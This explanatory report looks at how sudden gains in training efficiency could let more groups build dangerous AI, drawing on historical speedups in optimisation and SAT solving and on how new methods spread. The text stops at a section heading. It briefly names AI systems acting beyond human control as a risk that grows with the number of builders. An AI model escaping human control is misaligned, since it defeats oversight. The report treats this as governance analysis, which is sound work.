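# How sudden algorithmic efficiency gains would change who can build dangerous AI

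## What is an algorithmic efficiency gain, and why does it affect who can build dangerous AI?

An algorithmic efficiency gain is an improvement in training methods that lets developers build an equally capable AI system with less computation. Developers find such gains all the time, and they are mostly good because they make useful systems cheaper. But they can also make dangerous systems easier to build. Training the most capable systems takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies can do it, and governments rely on this limit when they decide whom to monitor and which exports to restrict. If a new method cut the computation needed a hundredfold within a few months, more groups could train such systems before anyone had put other safeguards in place.

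### What training takes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The numbers start out random. In the first and usually largest stage of training, a computer feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages, called post-training, refine the model with human feedback or practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

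Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". How much compute a run takes depends on the size and design of the network, the amount and quality of the data, how often the developer reuses that data, and the training algorithm. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data defines as a single arithmetic calculation such as an addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the run that produces a model. A run of 10^26 FLOP contains a hundred million billion billion of them. (FLOP counts an amount of work, as miles count distance; the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second.)

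Developers rarely publish their compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to 100,000 chips running continuously for more than three months. The run also used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. These estimates rely on vague public statements from xAI and could be well off, but they suggest a rule of thumb that a dollar bought roughly 10^18 FLOP of training at 2025 prices.

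The best available figure for 2026 models is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. A run one year after Grok 4 that followed these trends would take about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and cost about $1.7 billion. Individual developers can depart from the trend, and Epoch AI noted that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. A fair working figure for a frontier run in 2026 is more than 10^27 FLOP, at a cost of a billion dollars or more.

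The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. Much of the rest went to working out what to run. A company that follows a known method can skip much of that search, so it can spend much less than the company that got there first.

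Few organisations can pay either price at the frontier. The first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated. At the end of 2025, five large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute. Even a leading developer may have to rent from a rival. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity.

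This concentration makes compute attractive to regulators. Anyone with a copy of a dataset, algorithm or trained model can pass it on. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects from a supply chain with very few firms at its key steps, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a building that draws a conspicuous amount of power. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments can detect compute, count it and deny it to people, which they can hardly do with the other inputs. Caputo (2025) adds that because models' abilities have risen fairly regularly with training compute, a regulator who knows the size of a run can roughly guess how capable the resulting model will be.

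### Measuring the gain

Suppose the old method needs 100 units of compute to produce a model that reaches a certain score on a test, and a new method needs 20. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs = 100 ÷ 20 = 5

A developer who adopts the new method but still uses 100 units of compute gets a model that would have needed 500 units under the old method. Researchers call those 500 units effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain. The same fivefold gain therefore lets a poorer developer build the previous best model with a fifth of the compute, while a richer developer can use it to build a better model than anyone had before.

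The ratio holds only for a stated level of ability, and it can be misleading because developers can tune a model to do well on a particular test without making it much better at real work. It can also change with the size of the run. A trick that saves half the compute in a small experiment may save 90% at the frontier, or nothing. Epoch AI, which calls the same ratio "compute efficiency gain", warns that the usual assumption of one fixed multiplier at every scale is too simple. A gain that appears only in very large runs does little for a small developer.

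A fivefold saving in compute cuts a project's total cost by less than fivefold, because it doesn't reduce staff costs. In an older study of what frontier models cost to develop, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of the cost to hardware, 2–6% to energy and 29–49% to research staff. If a project spends 60% of its budget on hardware and energy and 40% on staff, a tenfold efficiency gain cuts hardware and energy to 6% of the original budget while staff costs stay at 40%, so the total falls to 46%. Chips therefore stop being the obstacle well before the project becomes cheap, and most of the remaining cost is skilled staff.

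### Four savings that are easy to confuse

People say that AI is "getting cheaper" and may mean any of four things, with quite different consequences for who can build what.

Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation. Epoch AI's trend data show that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which accounts for most of the gap between compute growing fivefold a year and cost growing 3.5-fold. The number of operations in a run stays the same, so a law that counts operations covers a run of 10^26 FLOP as before. Developers also have to obtain the new chips to benefit, and governments can block their sale.

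Better training algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The standard example is the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Once a better algorithm is public, a competent team can use it on the chips it already has, without making a purchase that anyone could notice.

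Better data also reduces the number of operations needed, and it may have contributed more than the phrase "algorithmic progress" suggests. Developers once trained on raw web pages. They now filter their text heavily and commission or generate material aimed at the skills they want. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured progress in AI software comes from these improvements in data, though it concedes that its numbers don't fully add up. An extreme case is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Because distillation requires a stronger model to already exist, it helps developers catch up but doesn't help anyone get there first. Good data also costs money (one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion), and a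 developer who reads a paper about a dataset still has to obtain the data.

Finished models have also become cheaper to run. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is the cost of using a model that has already been trained, so the drop matters a great deal to someone who has a dangerous model and wants to run a thousand copies, but hardly at all to someone who would have to train one first. Of the four, only better algorithms and better data reduce the compute needed for training. In this report, "algorithmic" covers improvements in method, including methods for making or choosing data.

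Needing less compute is also different from needing less data. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Humans are very sample-efficient, since a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words a language model is trained on. But a learner can become more sample-efficient by doing more computation. A method that needs a tenth of the usual text but does a hundred times as much arithmetic on each sentence is ten times as sample-efficient and uses ten times as much compute. Conversely, a design that skips part of the network for each word saves arithmetic but reads just as much text. If somebody built an AI that "learns like a human", we therefore wouldn't know from that alone whether more people could afford to train one.

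### Building a dangerous system, or getting hold of one

A dangerous capability here means an ability that could cause mass harm. Examples are substantial help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and the ability of a system to act beyond human control. The definition deliberately excludes lesser harms, such as a chatbot insulting people or writing spam, which nobody proposes to prevent by controlling the world's chips.

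Training compute is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models that are dangerous but need little compute, such as specialised military systems, as one limit of governing AI through its hardware. Compute was never a barrier to building these systems, so an efficiency gain changes little. The concern is with abilities that so far appear only in very large general models.

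A person who wants such a model does not have to build it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card perform as well as frontier models did less than a year earlier. A trained model is also a file, so it can be stolen. Neither route requires training compute, so more efficient training does not directly make either one easier. Both depend on a decision or a mistake by someone who already has the model. A company can test a model and decline to release it, or guard it better against theft.

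Building a model removes that dependence, because someone who can train it from scratch needs nobody's permission and inherits nobody's safeguards. The ability to build matters most when the danger comes from the system itself. A stolen copy helps with a weapon about as well as a home-made one, but the risk of a system escaping human control depends on how many separate teams are training at that level, because each of them can make a mistake without meaning any harm. More builders also create more chances for others to get a copy. If twenty organisations can build a model where three could before, twenty might publish it or have it stolen.

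### Why suddenness matters

Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Even without an algorithmic leap, many more developers can therefore build models that match one year's frontier a few years later. An algorithmic leap is a new method that delivers, within months, a gain that would have taken years at the earlier rate. Whether a gain counts as a leap depends on that rate. A sudden tenfold improvement would equal one year of progress if the rate is tenfold a year, but more than three years of progress if it is twofold.

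Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and algorithmic gains eventually cut that cost a hundredfold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the cost of matching the model falls to about $330 million after one year, $110 million after two, $37 million after three and $12 million after four. Each year a new group of developers can afford to build it, and governments and companies have time to see what the previous group did with it, change the rules and prepare defences. If the whole gain comes at once, the cost falls to $10 million as soon as others learn the method, and governments and companies lose those four years. It is doubtful that institutions could make use of a shorter warning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-creature who needs a whole day to say hello.

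When efficiency improves slowly, a government worried about a group of developers has time to restrict which chips they buy. After a sudden gain, who can build dangerous AI depends on the chips people already own or can rent that week, and there are plenty outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 occupies 100,000 H100s for about three months. After a hundredfold efficiency gain that held at this scale, 1,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time.

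A sudden efficiency gain would also make forecasts based on training compute unreliable. Caputo describes how regulators can roughly predict what a training run will produce from its size, but this relation comes from experience with existing methods. Slow improvement changes it a little each year, and analysts can correct for that. After a sudden hundredfold gain, a run of 10^25 FLOP could produce what used to take 10^27, and outsiders would have no record of earlier runs from which to predict this.

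## How large and how sudden were past speedups in optimisation and search?

Researchers have measured algorithmic gains in optimisation and search for longer than in AI training. Optimisation means finding the best of the possible plans, such as the cheapest production schedule, and search means working through possibilities, such as the moves in a chess game. In both fields, researchers can remove the effect of better hardware by timing an old program and a new one on the same computer. The speedup they measure is much the same as a compute-equivalent gain.

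Better algorithms made programs in the best-measured fields between 1.1 and 2 times faster each year, averaged over a decade or more. A few sudden improvements each matched four or five years of ordinary progress, and some individual problems went from hopeless to easy in one step.

### Linear programming and the 43-million-fold speedup

A linear program is the problem of finding the cheapest plan that respects a list of limits, where the cost and the limits are all simple sums. The field's most quoted speedup comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, repeats his example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. That is a speedup of 43 million times, with faster processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about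 43,000.

The 82-year figure appears to have been calculated rather than measured. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives timings for what appears to be the same model, which has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby, who helped create CPLEX and Gurobi, two of the leading commercial solvers, ran three versions of CPLEX on one computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Software alone made the model 43,500 times faster to solve. On a computer a thousand times slower, the 29.8 days would become 82 years.

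A 43,000-fold speedup over 15 years averages about a doubling each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) calculates a speedup of 2 times a year up to 1997 and 2.1 times a year after that. These rates are based on only three timings, which can't show whether the gain was steady or came in steps. The entire 480-fold improvement between 1988 and 1997 could have come in a single year.

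Linear programming software as a whole improved in a sixteen-year burst, with a stall before and after. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that practitioners in the mid-1980s thought the software had matured. Nearly all of it used the simplex algorithm of 1947, which moves from corner to corner of the space of allowed plans. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a method that cuts through the interior of that space. Researchers had turned this line of work into practical programs by about 1991, and the competition also revived work on simplex, which unexpectedly kept up. Between 1988 and 2004 CPLEX became about 3,300 times faster at linear programs on average, and the speedup on Grötschel's model was 13 times that average. Bixby found essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms after 2004.

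Later measurements also show that progress slowed. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared the best solvers from around 2001 with the best from 2020 and found a ninefold gain from algorithms and about a twentyfold gain from hardware. Since then, some researchers have moved to simpler methods that suit graphics chips. In *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026), the fastest such solver was 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast as Gurobi's interior-point method across 992 problems, depending on the accuracy required. Part of that advantage presumably comes from the chips.

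### A tenfold step in mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. The solver starts by ignoring that requirement. If the answer is 3.5 aircraft, it splits the problem into two cases, one with at most 3 and one with at least 4, and solves each. Repeated splitting can produce millions of cases. Solvers reduce that number with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

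Here the evidence is detailed enough to show individual jumps. In 2007 Bixby ran twelve successive versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 onwards, on 1,892 real-world problems and identical computers. He compared each version with the one before and multiplied the average speedups together, which gave a total speedup of about 29,500 times. The two largest upgrades came in 1994, when a variant of simplex matured and CPLEX became nearly 5.5 times faster, and in 1998, when it became more than 10 times faster. Together these two account for a factor of about 55, which leaves about 540 for the other nine upgrades, or roughly a doubling each.

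The 1998 step meets this report's definition of an algorithmic leap. Without it, CPLEX improved by about 1.65 times a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes four and a half years. The leap contained little new theory. Mathematicians had been publishing relevant ideas, such as cutting planes, for some thirty years, but commercial solvers had used almost none of them until CPLEX's developers set out to add as many as they could at once. The techniques also work better together, as Koch and colleagues point out, because when one removes some variables, another can remove more. That is why *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, attributes the gains to decades of accumulated improvements rather than to any single technique. A backlog of unused ideas can still produce a sudden gain when somebody combines them.

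No later upgrade brought as large a speedup. Bixby lists six for Gurobi from 2009 onwards, each of which made it between 1.3 and 2.5 times faster, and which together made it 43 times faster. He puts the total speedup since 1991 at more than 1.3 million times, or 1.8 times a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) fits a doubling time of 13 months to similar data, and warns that the curve is smooth partly because it averages many problems of different difficulty.

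The size of the speedup also depends heavily on how one calculates it. Koch and colleagues cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, the first and last in Bixby's series. Lodi found an average speedup of 68, compared with Bixby's 29,500. The time limit probably explains the difference. The 1991 version could solve only 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, against 67% for the 2007 version, and a direct comparison leaves out any time the old version would have needed beyond the limit. Bixby's method compares successive versions, so harder problems enter the calculation as they become solvable. Multiplying the results gives a projection of how long the old program would have taken, which nobody has observed.

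| Problems | Period | Speedup from algorithms | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 2.0 | Bixby |
| Linear programs, average | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.7 | Bixby |
| Linear programs, average | 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.1 | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer, version by version | 1991–2007 | 29,500 | 1.9 | Bixby |
| Mixed-integer, first against last | 1991–2007 | 68 | 1.3 | Lodi, in Koch and colleagues |
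| Mixed-integer, average | 2001–2020 | 50 | 1.2 | Koch and colleagues |

Speedups are larger on harder problems. When Bixby and others compared the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX on 758 mixed-integer problems, the average speedup was 12, but it was 528 on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. According to Koch and colleagues, a problem typically first goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm. Better algorithms and hardware then steadily reduce the time it takes until it is easy, after which only hardware helps. Koch and colleagues' speedup figure of 50 leaves out the first stage because it covers only problems that the old solvers could finish. It excludes another 149 problems in their test collection that no old solver could finish within 24 hours.

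### Old solvers on new computers

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Engineers use SAT solvers to find errors in chip designs. In the early 1990s a typical solver guessed a value for one variable, followed the consequences and backed up when it reached a contradiction. In the later 1990s solvers began to work out which guesses had caused the contradiction and to add a condition that permanently ruled out that combination. Researchers call this change the "CDCL revolution", after conflict-driven clause learning.

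The effect was enormous on some problems. Grace reproduces solving times collected by João Marques-Silva, one of the method's inventors, in which the time for one test problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a factor of about 16,000. However, Marques-Silva picked the problems to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what computers he used. The time for another problem on his list fell only from 41 seconds to 1.2, and one problem remained unsolved throughout.

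*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) provides a fairer test by running solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 computer and solvers from 2016–2019 on a 1999 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of the same 200 problems. The new solvers on the old computer solved 77, 98 and 106 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 71, 76 and 93. Each group solved 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. On these problems, twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

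This comparison misses most of the gain from CDCL, because all three old solvers already learned from contradictions. To examine that earlier step, Fichte and colleagues also ran programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented methods from different periods in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's basic solver of the older type solved 4 of the 200 problems and his CDCL solver solved 98. When another program simplified each problem first, they solved 45 and 104. CDCL therefore made a large difference, but a more ordinary improvement could close a good part of the gap.

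Progress afterwards was slower. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, and found that the times fell by an average of 35% over two years, or a speedup of about 1.2 times a year. Times again fell faster on hard problems than on easy ones.

The results are more lopsided in Bixby's field, where he estimates that a 2017 mixed-integer solver on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2017 computer. He reached that estimate by multiplying speedups, so it deserves less confidence than an experiment run on the old machine.

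### Chess and Go

Game programs are harder to compare because the usual measure is playing strength. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a larger gap between two players means a higher chance that the stronger one wins. Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, perhaps half of it due to hardware. Progress was smooth until the mid-2000s. Then virtually all the improvement between 2006 and 2013, about 250 points on equal hardware, came in one jump around 2008 with a new version of the program Rybka. That jump equals five years of progress at the long-run rate. One rating list exaggerates it because the list changed its computers at about the same time, but two other lists show the jump with no change of hardware.

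Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is a unit of handicap given to the weaker player. Hardware again accounts for about half of the improvement. Progress was uneven. In one annual challenge against young human players, the record improved by four stones in one year and then not at all for three. Grace's data end in 2013, three years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks and ran on far more hardware than earlier programs, so we can't infer the size of the algorithmic gain from its victory alone.

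### Are the famous cases typical?

People study linear programming and SAT partly because these fields improved so much. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the president's advisers drew a general conclusion about algorithms from linear solvers alone. For a broader sample, they searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 "families", each a set of algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list.

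They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the input. Suppose an old method for a list of n items takes n² steps and a new one takes n log n. The new method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. The same discovery therefore helps a user with a lot of data far more than a user with little. In one real family of algorithms, which finds the nearest neighbour of a point, the total improvement ranges from 15 times for a hundred items to about 4 million times for a hundred million.

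About half the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone replaced a method whose steps grow exponentially with problem size by one whose steps grow as a fixed power of it. The share of families that improved faster than computer hardware rises with problem size, from 18% at a thousand items to 30% at a million and 43% at a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those sizes.

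These averages cover decades in which very little happened most of the time. A family had only 1.44 improvements on average after its first algorithm, so nearly all its progress came in one or two steps. Sherry and Thompson contrast this with hardware, which improved smoothly. Their criterion also excludes most of the progress in SAT and mixed-integer solvers, where the worst case is still exponential and the gains came on problems that arise in practice. Training a neural network is closer to those solvers than to sorting, because it has no exact answer and developers judge it by how well it works. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that progress varies between problems than as a guide to the rate of progress in AI.

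### Why studies disagree about sudden progress

Grace concluded in 2013 that algorithmic improvements tend to be incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years. The steps in CPLEX and Rybka fit that conclusion, because a fourfold or tenfold step barely bends a curve that rises many thousandfold. Sherry and Thompson's findings fit it less well, but they look at individual theoretical discoveries, while Grace looks mostly at programs that combine many ideas, which smooths progress.

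The research project AI Impacts (2015, since updated) looked for sudden progress in technology generally. It checked 38 measures, from ship size to the strength of explosives, for "discontinuities", or jumps of at least ten years' progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century's progress, and they affected about a third of the measures. The researchers treat their figures as a loose upper bound because they mostly chose cases that looked discontinuous. None of the ten events was an improvement in software, and chess ratings showed no jump of even ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

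In a field that moves quickly, the lack of a ten-year jump is only weak reassurance, because a sudden gain must be very large to equal ten years of progress. If efficiency doubles every year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 1,000, so a sudden hundredfold gain would not qualify. The 1998 leap in mixed-integer programming doesn't qualify either. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a ten-year jump would be a factor of ten billion. Much smaller jumps could cause problems for laws and export controls.

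Grace (2020) also describes how gradual progress can have a sudden effect. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times faster than the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference on that route until they had the range to cross the ocean. Similarly, a small further efficiency gain can bring a problem within a solver's time limit or a project within an AI developer's budget.

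Reported speedups can be too high or too low, depending on which problems are measured. Grace thinks Grötschel's example was very likely chosen for its large speedup, and Koch and colleagues note that developers tune new solvers to well-known test problems, which makes the solvers look better than they are. Measuring only problems that the old program could solve leaves out the largest speedups. For a forecast about AI, averages over broad sets of problems are the safest guide to the ordinary rate of improvement, while extreme cases show what can happen on a particular task.

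### When a theoretical leap changes little in practice

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of their size. The older simplex method has no such guarantee, so by Sherry and Thompson's standard this was the most valuable kind of improvement. But simplex was already fast on nearly all real problems, and the ellipsoid method was slow on them. Despite serious attempts, no version of the ellipsoid method has performed satisfactorily in practice, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). Karmarkar's method, which followed five years after Khachiyan's proof, had a better guarantee and also led to useful software.

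Two results from 2026 raise the same issue. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard approach takes about n² steps, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, disproved this with a method that an internal Anthropic model had found. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992. The gain is the ratio of the two step counts:

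gain = n² ÷ n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a list of a trillion numbers (n = 10^12) this is 10^0.0096, or about 1.02, so the new method would save about 2% of the work if each of its steps took no longer than a step of the old one. Halving the work would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result matters for theory because other proofs relied on the assumption, but it doesn't make any computer program faster.

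Matrix multiplication is much more relevant to this report, since it makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n³ steps. Decades of theory had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can do better.

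For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes about 10^12 steps, while 10,000^2.25 is 10^9. On paper that is a thousandfold gain, which would greatly reduce the cost of AI training. But the exponent leaves out a constant factor, which can be large enough to cancel the gain at every size a computer can handle. The earlier record methods were already about 330 times faster on paper at this size, but Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of any method in that line since 1990, because the constants are so large. They also found that such inflated constants are unusual among algorithms, with matrix multiplication as the main exception.

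A proof about exponents does not show whether the new method has the same defect. To cut the cost of training, the method would need to have a small constant factor, limit rounding errors and suit chips whose circuits are built for the schoolbook method. A timed comparison on real hardware would show whether it lowers that cost.

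## How fast did those methods spread, and what held them back?

A faster method changes who can build something only once people other than its inventors can use it. The replication lag measures this delay as the time between the first system with a capability and the first comparable system from another developer. For the best-known methods in optimisation and game playing, the lag ranged from a few months to more than five years. It was longest for interior-point methods, whose owner kept the working details secret, and shortest for a Go-playing method that academics and hobbyists could test on an ordinary computer.

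### Interior-point methods, 1984–1991

Because an interior-point method cuts through the space of allowed plans, while simplex keeps to its corners, it needs some way to avoid running into the walls. One solution is a barrier, which is an extra cost that grows without limit as the plan approaches a boundary. If every quantity x in the plan must stay above zero, the computer minimises

cost − μ × (sum of ln x over all the quantities)

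where ln is the natural logarithm and μ sets the strength of the barrier. The computer then lowers μ in stages. Suppose the cost is simply x, so that the best allowed value is 0. The minimum of x − μ ln x lies at x = μ, so setting μ to 1, then 0.1, then 0.01 brings x steadily closer to 0 without ever touching it.

Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T's Bell Laboratories presented his linear programming method in April 1984. At each step it rescales the problem so that the current plan sits at the centre, then moves towards a better plan and stops short of the boundary of the allowed region. According to Schrijver's *The New Linear Programming Method of Karmarkar*, Karmarkar claimed it was about 50 times faster than simplex on the largest problems he had tried. His paper that December contained the method and a proof of its theoretical efficiency, but no computational details. At a symposium in August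 1985 he repeated his claims and gave a few comparisons, but refused to disclose his test problems, programs and running times in full. Colleagues complained that they couldn't reproduce his results, and E. M. L. Beale, a pioneer of commercial linear programming, told the *Boston Globe* that he habitually mistrusted "all secret mathematics".

Other researchers knew the idea but not how to make it run fast. The mathematician Matthew Saltzman described their problem in 1991 newsgroup posts, which he collected in Saltzman (1994), *Re: Square root algorithm patent*. Their versions needed as few steps as Karmarkar had predicted, but each step took too long. Each step requires solving a very large set of equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. Engineers in other fields had learned to order such equations so that most of the zeros stay zero during the calculation, which saves a lot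 of work. A textbook explained these techniques in 1981, but Karmarkar and his co-authors did not publish how to apply them to his method until 1989.

At the 1985 symposium, Margaret Wright presented a proof that Karmarkar's method, with suitable settings, was a special case of the barrier method in a 1968 book by Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, recounts that the book mentioned linear programs, but Fiacco and McCormick expected barriers to lose to simplex there and did not pursue them. Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, recalls that simplex was so dominant that using interior methods for linear programming was "unthinkable". Once researchers outside AT&T knew that the two methods were related, they could work from the published theory and no longer needed AT&T's version.

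AT&T obtained a patent in 1988 and began to sell the method as KORBX, a package of software and an eight-processor computer. Tech Monitor reported a launch price of $8.5 million, while Saltzman gives $8.9 million. Less than $2 million of that was for the computer, and the rest was for software, terminals and services. *An Empirical Evaluation of the KORBX® Algorithms for Military Airlift Applications* (1990) describes how the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command tried the system on its planning problems. But according to Saltzman, AT&T sold only two systems at the original price.

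In autumn 1989 David Shanno, Irvin Lustig and Roy Marsten compared their program, OB1, with published results for KORBX, and OB1 performed better. They gave the source code to researchers for free and sold the program to industry through Marsten's small company. AT&T then wrote to say that its patent covered all such algorithms and that they must not market the code. Their lawyer warned that challenging the patent would be very expensive, so they took a licence, found it unworkable and closed the business. They moved to CPLEX and helped to build an interior-point solver there, which they called a "barrier" code because AT&T's patent did not cover that word. Shanno adds that a member of the KORBX team told him the product really used a simpler method, which a Soviet mathematician had published in 1967. As far as Shanno knows, nobody has successfully implemented the exact algorithm in the patent.

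The low opinions that Shanno, Saltzman and Bixby had of AT&T's KORBX are not independent evidence. Shanno competed with AT&T, Saltzman had written a paper with him, and Bixby, whose history describes KORBX as largely unsuccessful, sold CPLEX. The dates are less open to dispute. About five and a half years after Karmarkar's presentation, there was a documented outside program that could compete with AT&T's, and about seven years after the presentation, such programs were generally available.

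People who never used an interior-point method benefited too, because the competition led developers to improve simplex. They mainly found better rules for choosing the next corner and better ways to handle large problems whose data are mostly zeros. Saltzman wrote in 1991 that the best programs of the two kinds regularly overtook each other. By 1994, according to *Theory and Practice for Interior-Point Methods*, both could handle problems that had once seemed intractable, and interior-point methods were ahead on many of the largest. So a company that keeps a new method to itself can still lose its lead, because news that a large gain is possible encourages rivals to improve the methods they already have.

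### Conflict-driven SAT solving, 1996–2005

In 1996 the program GRASP introduced conflict-driven learning, in which a SAT solver learns from the contradictions it reaches. The idea was public from the start, and other groups soon built learning solvers, such as relsat in 1997. Yet Fichte and colleagues date the era of these solvers from 2001, when a group at Princeton published Chaff.

Chaff made the idea fast enough for large industrial problems. A SAT problem consists of conditions such as "A or B or C or D", and a condition forces a choice only when all but one of its alternatives have failed. Earlier solvers spent much of their time checking for this. Chaff tracks just two alternatives in each condition and checks the rest only when one of them fails. It also chooses its next guess with a rule that favours variables from recent contradictions and needs little computation, while GRASP's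 rule needed a lot at every guess. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues report in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023) that the combination solved some problems in checking computer systems up to a hundred times faster than any other approach.

Rivals copied Chaff within about a year, and a published description was enough for a skilled team to do so. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) reports that the solver Limmat used Chaff's ideas to win the 2002 SAT competition, by a single problem in a tie-break, while Chaff's source code was not available.

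MiniSat then made the method accessible to people with less experience. *An Extensible SAT-solver* (Eén and Sörensson, 2003) aimed to give readers enough detail to write their own solver "in a very short time". MiniSat was small, and its licence let anyone use the code, including in commercial products. In 2005, MiniSat combined with a program that simplifies each problem beforehand won the competition by a large margin, and many later winners copied this approach. The competition also created a category for small modifications of MiniSat, which let a student with one good idea test it in a leading solver without building the rest.

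The SAT solver competitions restarted in 2002 after a gap of several years. In *The International SAT Solver Competitions*, Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues describe rules that required developers of prize-winning solvers to open their code for research, although Biere and colleagues note that the earliest contests had no such requirement. Entries grew from 25 solvers in 2002 to 78 in 2011, and most used conflict-driven learning. Järvisalo and colleagues credit the contests with much of the field's progress, though as organisers they had an interest in that conclusion.

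Better evidence comes from an experiment by Biere and colleagues, who ran two dozen historical solvers, nearly all of them competition winners, on the same computers and compared their performance. When a program grouped the solvers by similarity, the groups closely matched the solvers' release dates. New techniques soon turned up in other people's winning programs. If inventors had kept techniques to themselves, solvers from the same team should have clustered together across the years. The experiment can't show how quickly weaker teams caught up, because it included so few of their solvers.

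### Monte Carlo tree search in Go, 2006–2008

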